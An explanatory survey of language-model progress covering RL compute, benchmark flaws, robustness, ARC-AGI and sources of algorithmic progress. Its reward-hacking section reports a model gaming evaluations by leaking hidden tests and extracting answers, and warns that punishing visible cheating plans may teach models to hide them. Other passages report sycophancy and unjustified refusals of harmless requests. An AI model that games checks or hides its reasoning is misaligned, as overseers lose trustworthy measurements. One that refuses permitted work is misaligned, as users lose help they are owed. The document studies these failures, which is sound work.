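R1-Zero's RL training took about 101,000 GPU hours, less than 4% of the roughly 2.7 million that DeepSeek had earlier reported for pretraining the base model. At a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the RL training would cost $202,000.

In 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that RL would need far more compute as tasks grew longer. A reward that only marks an attempt right or wrong provides at most one bit of information. It provides less if the model nearly always fails, because another failure is expected. At a 2% success rate, the average is about 0.14 bits.

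In pretraining, the text supplies a right answer for every token. The scaling law predicts a loss of 1.94 nats per token for Chinchilla, or about 2.8 bits. At that loss, a model that reads 10,000 tokens receives up to 28,000 bits of information, while a model that writes a 10,000-token answer in RL receives at most one bit about whether it was right. Ord estimated that moving from pretraining to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

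During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero produced 5.3 million answers. Marking each one correct or incorrect provided at most one bit of information, for a total of less than 0.7 megabytes. That is far too little to describe school mathematics from scratch, which fits the view that most of the model's knowledge came from pretraining.

But a system can learn from more than its rewards. The results of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games carried less than 5 million bits, yet it became superhuman at Go because its network also learned from the moves its search rated highly at every position. Some bits are also more useful than others. Much of the information in ordinary text is unpredictable detail of no use to a model, while a reward concerns the task the developer wants done. Ord's calculation is a good reason to expect training on long tasks to take a lot of compute, but it can't be used to predict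 how well a system will perform after a given amount of training compute.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues measured that directly in a large 2025 study, which used more than 400,000 GPU hours and produced a training method called ScaleRL. They found that accuracy on new problems of the same kind as those in training follows an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

C is the compute used for RL, R₀ is the accuracy at the start, and A is the accuracy the run would approach with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, A is 60%, M is 10,000 GPU hours and B is 1. It reaches 40% after 10,000 hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000, so the first tripling of compute adds 10 percentage points and the second adds 6.

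The researchers used the early part of a run to predict how it would continue, and the prediction stayed accurate up to 100,000 GPU hours. Some design choices raised the ceiling A, while others, such as how the algorithm scales the advantages, mostly changed how quickly the model approached it. A method that is ahead in a short experiment can therefore fall behind in a long one. The ceiling is specific to one model, method and set of problems, and isn't a general limit on RL. Still, a developer can't count on fixing a poor method by running it for longer.

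### Gains with other explanations

Some reported gains from RL had little to do with learning to reason. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from Alibaba, with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

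Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right. Shao and colleagues traced the gain partly to GRPO's limit on each update, which tends to strengthen whatever the model already does most. Qwen often wrote its solutions as code, and those solutions were more likely to be right. Training raised the share of solutions written as code from 65% to more than 90%. An experimenter who tested a new reward only on Qwen could easily have credited the reward with this change.

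Another possible explanation is that the model's training data included the test. Researchers at Fudan University gave the same Qwen model the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, and it completed the rest word for word more than half the time. It could not do this with questions published after its release. When the researchers replaced the test with newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards improved the model steadily.

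DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts from its pretraining data because they shared word sequences with test questions. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this can't catch reworded questions, so tests published before 2024 may have leaked. Leaked questions can't explain R1-Zero's gain on a Chinese olympiad held after the base model's data ended. R1-Zero got 88.1% of the problems right, while DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base, got 43.2%.

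A low starting score can also exaggerate what RL achieved. Base models often put their answers in the wrong format, so automatic checks mark them wrong, and RL quickly fixes this. R1-Zero started at 15.6% on AIME 2024, but DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.2%. Measured from V3's score, R1-Zero's gain is 39 points instead of 62. V3 is also an imperfect baseline, because DeepSeek had trained it partly on solutions from an early version of R1.

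Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely discussed papers on RL in 2025 and found that many had understated the models' scores before RL. In several cases the original model, when tested properly, scored higher than the paper's RL-trained model. Small tests make the claimed gains even less reliable. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so a claimed improvement of a few points may mean only one more problem solved. These flaws don't undermine the large gains of o1 and R1, but they make many smaller claims from 2025 doubtful.

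### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend. DeepSeek observed this when it used a reward model to score the helpfulness of answers. The reward kept rising during training while the language model's performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used this reward only in the last 400 steps of R1's training, and did not use a reward model to score reasoning.

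Automatic checks are harder to exploit, but they test only part of what the designers want. Suppose two of eight programs pass a set of tests. One solves the problem, and the other finds the expected results in a hidden file and prints them. Both get an advantage of +1.73, so the update reinforces cheating as much as solving the problem. The agents that ran past the coin in CoinRun had the same problem, because reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level had earned the same reward in training.

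Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. In June 2026 the research organisation METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR used the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time.

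METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the contents of the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested the same way. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

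| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The figures differ so much because a few long tasks largely determine the result. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 20-hour tasks, cheats in eight and honestly completes the other two. Its success rate on those tasks is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 100% if it counts as success. If METR excludes the eight attempts, the rate is also 100%, but it is based on only two attempts. In the real test, excluding the attempts with cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

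Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a way around them. Counting cheating as success gives the model the same credit for finding a hidden answer as for doing the work. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

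RL is a likely contributor to the cheating, because it reinforces any behavior that passes the check. The test doesn't prove that RL caused the cheating, though, and METR thinks the wording of the tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats.

Punishing a model in training whenever its chain of thought reveals a plan to cheat may teach it to leave the plan out and cheat anyway. In 2024, OpenAI chose not to train o1's chain of thought to follow the company's policies, saying it wanted to be able to monitor the model's reasoning. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was open enough to detect, but warned that a later model that appeared to cheat much less might only be better at hiding it.

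## 2023 to 2026: which weaknesses the newest language models still have

Between late 2022 and late 2025, researchers reported that language models invented references, miscounted the letters in a word and abandoned correct answers when a user objected. Most of these reports describe models that few people still use. In November 2026, two researchers at Stanford checked how many of the findings still hold.

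### Fifty findings tested again

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, chose 50 widely cited findings and repeated the tests on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding they fitted a trend line to the results by release date and compared its value on 30 September 2026 with the original result:

e = effect in September 2026 / effect in the original paper

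A finding counts as expired if e is 0.2 or less. In 2023, for example, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited did not exist, so that finding expires once the trend falls to 11%, which is 0.2 times 55%. It has now expired, and recent models rarely invent references.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of a long text, abandoning correct answers when challenged |
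| Weakened | 17 | Reversal curse, invented names of software packages, giving in to prompts designed to get round safety training |
| Persists | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 | Favouring the model's own writing, praising whatever the user prefers, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

The traits that disappeared lasted about 16 months on average after publication, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a *Nature* report on the analysis. Models stopped overcomplicating simple mathematical problems within about six weeks, but kept describing Black women as resilient for more than three years.

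Most of the findings that no longer hold described failures at tasks with a right answer. Developers can detect such failures and train against them fairly easily. The three weaknesses that grew involve tasks with no obvious right answer to check, and training on human approval may even encourage a model to praise what the user likes.

The analysis is a blog post that was not peer reviewed. Its trend line can fall below the threshold while some individual models still show the full effect. The original prompts had also been public for months or years, so newer models may have been trained on them. A test with the same prompts can't show whether developers fixed the general weakness or only its best-known examples.

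Slower publication has problems too. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, cites an April 2026 *PLOS One* paper claiming that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain exam questions. The *PLOS One* paper tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

A weakness that the newest models no longer have can still cause problems. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, told *Nature* that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including old ones.

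### Facts learned in one direction

The reversal curse, a language model's failure to recall a fact in the opposite order from its training text, has weakened but not disappeared. Berglund, Tong and colleagues described it in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each worded in many ways. Some facts put the name first, as in "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies", and others put the description first. When questions followed the training order, the model gave the right name for 97% of description-first facts and the right description for 50% of name-first facts. When questions reversed the order, it was almost never right. Given the description from a name-first fact, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

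The training objective explains why. Training on the sentence about Hawthorne raises the probability that a model assigns to "Abyssal Melodies" after "Uriah Hawthorne". The model never has to predict "Uriah Hawthorne" after "Abyssal Melodies" in that sentence, so gradient descent gets no direct signal to change that probability.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This test is less convincing because a great deal of text about Tom Cruise mentions his mother, but little text starts from her. The invented facts don't have this problem, since the researchers controlled all the training text about them.

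The curse applies to facts stored in the parameters. Even the older models could usually reverse the sentence about Hawthorne when it was in the prompt. In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this ability to improve the fine-tuning data. They had a model write out what follows from each training text, including the reversed statements, and added these to the data, which improved its answers to reversed questions. Golovneva and colleagues had earlier got a similar benefit by training on text in both directions.

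Both remedies supply the missing direction as extra data, so the network still doesn't infer the reverse of a fact without it. Queen and Zou classify the reversal curse as weakened in recent models and group it with other structural limits, such as difficulty with questions that require combining two stored facts.

### School problems with changed details

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple asked in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) whether models had learned to solve school mathematics problems or had partly memorised them. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a standard set of these problems, into templates in which the names and numbers could change. They made 50 versions of each template, giving 50 tests of 100 questions each. The tests should be about equally hard.

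The scores varied from one set of questions to another. One small model, Phi-3.5-mini, scored about 15 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst. Most models also had a lower average score on these sets than on the original questions.

Chance could explain much of the variation. If a model is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of

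√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points. Across 50 such tests, the highest score will typically exceed the lowest by about 18 points, even if the model is equally good at all the versions. The lower averages are better evidence of memorisation, though they were small for the strongest models. GPT-4o lost only 0.3 points.

Adding irrelevant details to the problems lowered accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On problems like this one, accuracy fell by as much as 65 points, and by 17.5 points for the preview of OpenAI's o1.

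Nearly every number in a school problem is needed for the answer, so using every number is a shortcut that usually works in training. A pupil might also assume that the small kiwis were mentioned for a reason, so the models' errors could come from misunderstanding the task. But the models often still failed when the prompt included solved examples that ignored such details, which makes that explanation less likely.

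The evidence on 2026 models is indirect. By 2024, changing the names and numbers in a problem barely affected the best model, and Queen and Zou found that five of the nine reasoning failures they re-tested no longer occurred. Neither result directly shows how a current model handles irrelevant details in an unfamiliar kind of problem.

### Puzzles that need hundreds of moves

In June 2025 another Apple team, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase one step at a time. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs take 7 and ten take 1,023.

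On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but both kinds failed completely beyond a certain level of difficulty. Near that level, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had room to continue. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as a sign of basic limits in how the models reason.

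Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Anthropic's Claude Opus listed as his co-author. He argued that the models had run out of space because they had to write out every move. When he asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, they wrote one. In the river-crossing puzzles, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together. Lawsen pointed out that no solution exists for six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted failures on those puzzles against the models.

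Lawsen later described the reply as a joke that contained mistakes. The impossible puzzles were an error in the original study, but the limit on output length explains only part of the results. At about ten tokens per move, the 64,000 tokens allowed were enough for the 4,095 moves that 12 discs take, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet often failed at about eight discs, which take 255 moves.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles. Once they removed the impossible cases, a reasoning model solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs. It still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, even when it could work in stages. The number of steps alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model fails.

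Small errors also accumulate over a long task. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time completes 255 moves without an error about 77% of the time, but 4,095 moves less than 2% of the time.

In late 2025, Meyerson and colleagues at the company Cognizant used a small OpenAI model to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes over a million moves. They asked the model for one move at a time, giving it the current position and the rule to follow. Several copies of the model answered each time, and the system chose a move only when it had a clear lead in votes. The final solution had no errors, but people had supplied the plan and the method of checking. The experiment shows that unreliable steps can be made reliable, but it did not test whether the model could find the plan itself.

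Newer models also manage much longer tasks without such help. On METR's strictest scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol completed half of the coding tasks that would each take a person about 11 hours. A model with a general inability to reason over many steps would be unlikely to do this. However, a coding agent can run its program and correct mistakes, and Apple's test gave the models no such tools.

### Reworded questions

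Changing a few names or adding an irrelevant sentence changes the problem slightly. A stricter test of robustness changes only how the question looks. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) did this to six multiple-choice tests by adding typing errors, extra spaces, quotation marks or irrelevant context, or by paraphrasing the questions. Human and automatic judges found that 99.8% of the altered questions they checked still contained everything needed to answer them.

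The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points. For each kind of change, the researchers took the most harmful version on each test.

| Model | Changes to words and spacing | Symbols around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
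| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Larger models cope much better with stray symbols, but not much better with damaged words. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, so a narrow lead on a public ranking may depend on how the questions are formatted.

Average accuracy can hide how often individual answers change. Suppose two models each answer ten questions in ten wordings, and both get 90% right. One gets nine questions right in every wording and always fails the tenth. The other gets every question right in nine wordings and wrong in one. Romanou and colleagues separate the two patterns by splitting the variance of the results:

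total variance = variance between questions + average variance between wordings of the same question

Both models have a total variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The brittleness score is the share of this variance that comes from the wording. It is 0 for the first model, whose variance is all between questions, and 1 for the second, whose variance is all between wordings.

This share was about half for most of the open models and above a quarter for the two commercial ones. A high share doesn't always mean a large loss of accuracy. If a model gets 99% right and its few remaining errors all depend on the wording, its brittleness score is 1, but rewording lowers its accuracy very little. This is probably why MMLU, an exam that strong models have nearly mastered, had one of the highest shares.

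When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy rose, but the most harmful wording changes still lowered it by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without written reasoning. GPT-5 was tested with minimal reasoning, so its figures probably exaggerate its weakness. Both models date from 2025. Each answered every version only once, so some of the apparent effect of wording may be random variation, and choosing the most harmful version also tends to pick out unlucky results.

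In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that models mostly become robust on a task as they master it, without separate work on robustness. They tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, asking each question in 24 versions that changed the wording, the examples in the prompt or the randomness of the output. They counted a model as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency.

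Some connection is inevitable, since a model that is always right is also always consistent. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how consistent a model would be if its errors fell at random. A model that is right 96% of the time would be right in all 24 versions only

0.96²⁴ ≈ 38%

of the time. On film reviews, where every model was 95–97% accurate, the actual consistency was between 81% and 94%. The errors were concentrated on a few difficult reviews, and most of the others were easy for the models however the researchers presented them.

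This is good evidence that poor results on difficult tests exaggerate how erratic models are on easy ones, but weaker evidence for the paper's suggestion that researchers could pay less attention to robustness. Even on the film reviews, between 6% and 19% of the answers changed at least once. Two OpenAI models with almost the same accuracy on a reading test were 78% and 56% consistent, so consistency depends on the model as well as the task. The experiments also left out closed models and deliberate attacks.

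Findings differ on whether the kind of change matters. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that different changes acted like interchangeable noise, but in *Brittlebench* damaged words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy about 17 times as much as paraphrases did. The two groups used different changes and measures, but the gap between damaged words and paraphrases is too large to treat all rewording alike.

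### Habits applied in the wrong setting

A model may also understand a question but respond in the wrong way. When somebody asks Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it may reply, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces such mistakes to the way developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

This stage, called post-training, combines many separate datasets. One might teach the model to write code, another to correct false claims, and another to refuse dangerous requests. The model may also learn accidental features of each dataset. If the coding examples use unusually formal language, for instance, it may learn to treat formal language as a request for code. This resembles a shortcut in image recognition, but the right rule is less clear. For example, examples of refusal rarely show exactly where refusal should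 stop.

Murray and colleagues built a program to search for such mistakes. It starts with a long list of features that a prompt might have, such as being in Russian or demanding a yes-or-no answer. One language model writes prompts that combine up to five features, the target model answers them, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how inappropriate it is. The program keeps the prompts with the highest scores and gives each feature a weight

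w(a) = sum of the scores of the saved prompts that have feature a

If a feature appears in two saved prompts with scores of 91 and 73, its weight is 164. A feature that appears in only one prompt, with a score of 31, has a weight of 31, so the next round uses the first feature about five times as often. After several rounds, the search concentrates on combinations that regularly cause trouble.

It found misplaced habits in every model tested. GPT-5.1 responded to everyday advice about the weather with a computer program, apparently because the advice repeated the word "if". Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers. When a parent wrote about accidentally locking a child in a room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle and answered that the boy was a donkey.

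In the search for unjustified refusals, all 75 final prompts caused one in Sonnet 4.5, but only 1% did in Opus 4.5. These rates don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the program selected prompts that caused failures. But the failures were repeatable. When the researchers reworded each prompt 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each version, the model usually still failed in tens of percent of cases.

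Outsiders can't inspect the training data of these commercial models, so the researchers looked for causes in Tülu 3, an open model with published data. They traced several of its mistakes to patterns in that data, and confirmed the link by changing the data and retraining the model. The same explanation is plausible for the commercial models but unproven. The results also suggest that better data could correct such mistakes once someone has found them.

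### How quickly a system learns something new

The tests so far measure skills that developers could train for. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out the technical detail, his formula amounts to

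intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

If two systems with the same small amount of prior knowledge reach the same skill at a game, one after ten games and the other after ten thousand, the first is far more intelligent by this measure. The full definition relies on quantities that nobody can calculate exactly, so Chollet designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to limit the influence of prior knowledge and experience by making every task new.

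Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule, such as filling all enclosed areas with yellow, turns the first grid in every pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules involve only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the fact that objects persist.

On the tests run by the ARC Prize Foundation, GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. That December, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. It had trained on some of the public tasks. By 2026 the price had also fallen, and the foundation verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per task.

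ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with rules that interact or depend on context. The released version of o3 scored about 3%. Less than a year later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. People have solved all of the games. The score at launch depended on how many actions a system needed, compared with a human baseline:

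score for a level = (human actions / system's actions)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A low score can mean that the system explored wastefully or that it failed to finish. For example, a system would score about 63% if it completed every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or if it matched the baseline on 63% of the levels and failed the rest.

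The best language model scored 0.5% at the launch. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. The ARC Prize Foundation also reported 99.9% for Astra on the day it published the 62.7% score.

The two September figures come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that sends the model each screen, carries out the action the model chooses, and determines how much of the earlier game the model can still see. The 62.7% came from the standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike. The other harness used features that OpenAI had designed to manage a model's context, which is the text and images available to it at one time. Context matters in a long game because a model that loses track of earlier discoveries has to make them again.

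The 37-point difference is therefore between two set-ups on the same day, and doesn't measure progress over time. The standard figure is better for comparing models, and the other is useful for judging what Astra can do with its developer's software. OpenAI said Astra saturates the test, while the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

In either case, the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% within six months shows that language models can learn an unfamiliar game from a modest number of actions. It doesn't settle whether they are efficient learners in Chollet's sense. The test counts actions inside the game but not experience from training, and developers who know the format can train models on thousands of similar games. Chollet's formula would divide by all that practice, which would lower the models' efficiency score.

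### Faults in the tests

Scores can also mislead when the answer key is wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a fault in a real program and must repair the code. Hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI helped select the benchmark's 500 problems in 2024, partly to remove unfair ones.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems, chosen because its models often failed them. At least 59.4% of them (about 82) had tests that rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that the description never mentioned. Because of how the problems were chosen, the rate among the other 362 is probably much lower.

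Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the set. A model that repaired every fault properly might therefore score as little as 84%. A higher score requires passing some of the flawed tests, which a model can do by luck or by remembering the original repair. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

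Unfair tests lower a model's score and leaked answers raise it, by amounts that vary from model to model. A two-point difference near the top of the ranking is therefore weak evidence of which model is better at programming.

Newer expert-level tests have had errors too. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, after finding faults in 42% of them. Some of the models' apparent remaining weaknesses may therefore be due to mistakes in the tests.

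### Test scores and everyday work

Even an error-free test may cover only the tidier part of a job. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared METR's time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published in late 2026 about work inside their own companies. He used the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time.

Naam estimated that this was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmark scores were about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

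Part of the gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers who may not know the code, and an expert in that code could be up to ten times as fast. A job that METR times at 160 minutes might take an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes. If the full factor of ten applied, the gaps would shrink to about four and three.

An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose 15% of requests fail because they are ambiguous or because a tool breaks. To reach 80% overall, a model would need to succeed on about 94% of the remaining requests, since 0.85 × 0.94 ≈ 0.80. Models are that reliable only on short tasks, so the horizon falls steeply. Naam raised OpenAI's published figure to allow for such failures, but the size of the correction is uncertain.

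The data come from two companies, which decide what counts as a success and which tasks to include. Their employees may also give the models harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. The factors of 33 and 41 are therefore unreliable, but that doesn't make the benchmark estimates a good guide to office work.

Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour tasks a program can mark as right or wrong. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs the same kind of task, so models get the most practice on work that resembles the tests. A vague request from a colleague, with no automatic check and a goal that changes halfway through, is less like the tasks they train on. METR recognises the problem and has been working on messier tasks.

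## 2024 to December 2026: measurements of what drives the bursts

There are four main explanations of why progress came in bursts. Good ideas may be rare, so progress jumps when one arrives. Computing power may have grown until existing ideas began to work, as both the Bitter Lesson and the hardware lottery suggest. Training data may have improved. Or progress may have been fairly smooth but looked uneven because of the measure chosen. Since 2024 researchers have tried to measure how much each contributed, mostly for language models.

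### What the ideas were worth

A common way to measure the value of an idea is by how much compute it saves. In 2024, Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of past language models and estimated that better methods had cut the compute needed to reach a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Developers' use of compute grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. Whitfill argued in 2025 that the two trends are hard to separate in historical data, and that the true saving may be about ten times smaller.

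Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual ideas behind the 22,000-fold saving in compute. They trained a small modern Transformer, swapped its components for older versions one at a time, and measured how much more compute each older version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components saved less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the move from LSTM to Transformer, saved a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Improvements can overlap, for example when two both make training more stable. Judging by other published work, the ideas they did not test added less than another factor of ten, so the researchers could explain a saving of less than 100-fold at small scale.

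Their explanation for the missing savings is that some ideas are worth more when there is more compute. The scaling laws show how this can happen. Suppose the loss of each design, measured above the lowest loss that any model could reach, falls as a power of compute C:

LSTM: loss above the minimum = a C^−α

Transformer: loss above the minimum = b C^−β

If β is larger than α, the Transformer's loss falls faster and its lead keeps growing. The saving is the LSTM's compute divided by the compute with which a Transformer reaches the same loss. Solving the two equations gives

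saving ∝ C^(1 − α/β)

where C is the LSTM's compute. If α is 0.08 and β is 0.10, for example, the saving grows as C^0.2. An idea that saves a factor of 10 at one budget then saves a factor of 100 at a budget 100,000 times larger. If the two exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every budget.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the compute saved by using Transformers instead of LSTMs grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend extends to the compute budgets of 2017, the ratio is about 77. The later changes to the Transformer that they tested hardly affected its scaling exponent, so those changes seem to save about the same proportion of compute at any scale.

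Switching from Kaplan's scaling rule to Chinchilla's also became more valuable as compute budgets grew. The two rules give similar model sizes for small budgets and increasingly different sizes for larger ones, so following Kaplan's wasted more and more compute.

Adding up these effects at 2023 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a total saving of 3,360-fold. Replacing LSTMs with Transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule accounts for a factor of 352, and changing to Chinchilla's rule for another 3.7. Because savings multiply, their shares have to be compared as logarithms:

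log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 0.88

Two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. This supports the view that a few rare ideas mattered most, but they mattered so much only because compute kept growing. Ho's figure of 22,000 is about 6.5 times the reconstructed gain.

The result also shows how growth in compute can look like steady progress in methods. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, with the exponents in the example above, the Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM would rise by about 33% a year after 2017 even if nobody had another idea. Measured against the 2017 Transformer, the same period would show no progress. The measured speed of progress in methods therefore depends on which old method a researcher picks for comparison.

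However, the figure of 352 is a projection from experiments whose largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. Small errors in the exponents make a large difference when extrapolated that far. If the saving grew as C^0.15 instead of C^0.2, a ten-million-fold increase in compute would multiply the saving by 11 instead of 25. Kaplan's rule shows the risk, because it came partly from extrapolating the behaviour of small models. Gundlach and colleagues also note that it is unclear which rule many developers followed. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grew across the range they tested is stronger than the evidence that it reached any particular size by 2023.

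The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, is evidence that small ideas can add up too. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 have made training 33 times faster, cutting it from about 45 minutes to under two. The average gain was about 4.4% per improvement, without any single advance on the scale of the Transformer. But the contest measures time on fixed hardware, so clever programming counts as well as better learning methods, and a trick that speeds up one small model may not help a large one.

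### What the data were worth

Gundlach and colleagues compared designs trained on the same kind of text, so their experiments could not detect improvements in the text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, varied both the design and the text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public dataset and a published recipe for building and training a model, then trained small models using different combinations of recipe and dataset. A model built with the 2019 recipe and trained on 2025 data shows what the newer data contributed, and the opposite combination shows what the newer recipe contributed.

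They compared these models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Comparing their loss on one fixed text would have been unfair because each model had learned from a different collection. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so together they would reduce it by a factor of about 44.

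The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, public datasets drew on the whole web, and their makers had trained classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model and removed the others.

The two studies measured different things, so they appear to disagree about what mattered. Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their study leaves out the largest item in Gundlach and colleagues' account, the switch to the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues left data out of their total because they considered the available estimate, a saving of at most threefold, too uncertain. The studies agree fairly well where they overlap, since both found that recent improvements in model design save less than a factor of ten in small models.

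Part of the remaining difference may come from the tests. A filter that prefers pages resembling textbooks could help a model answer exam questions without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. This would raise its scores on Patel and Han's tests but might not improve a general measure of loss.

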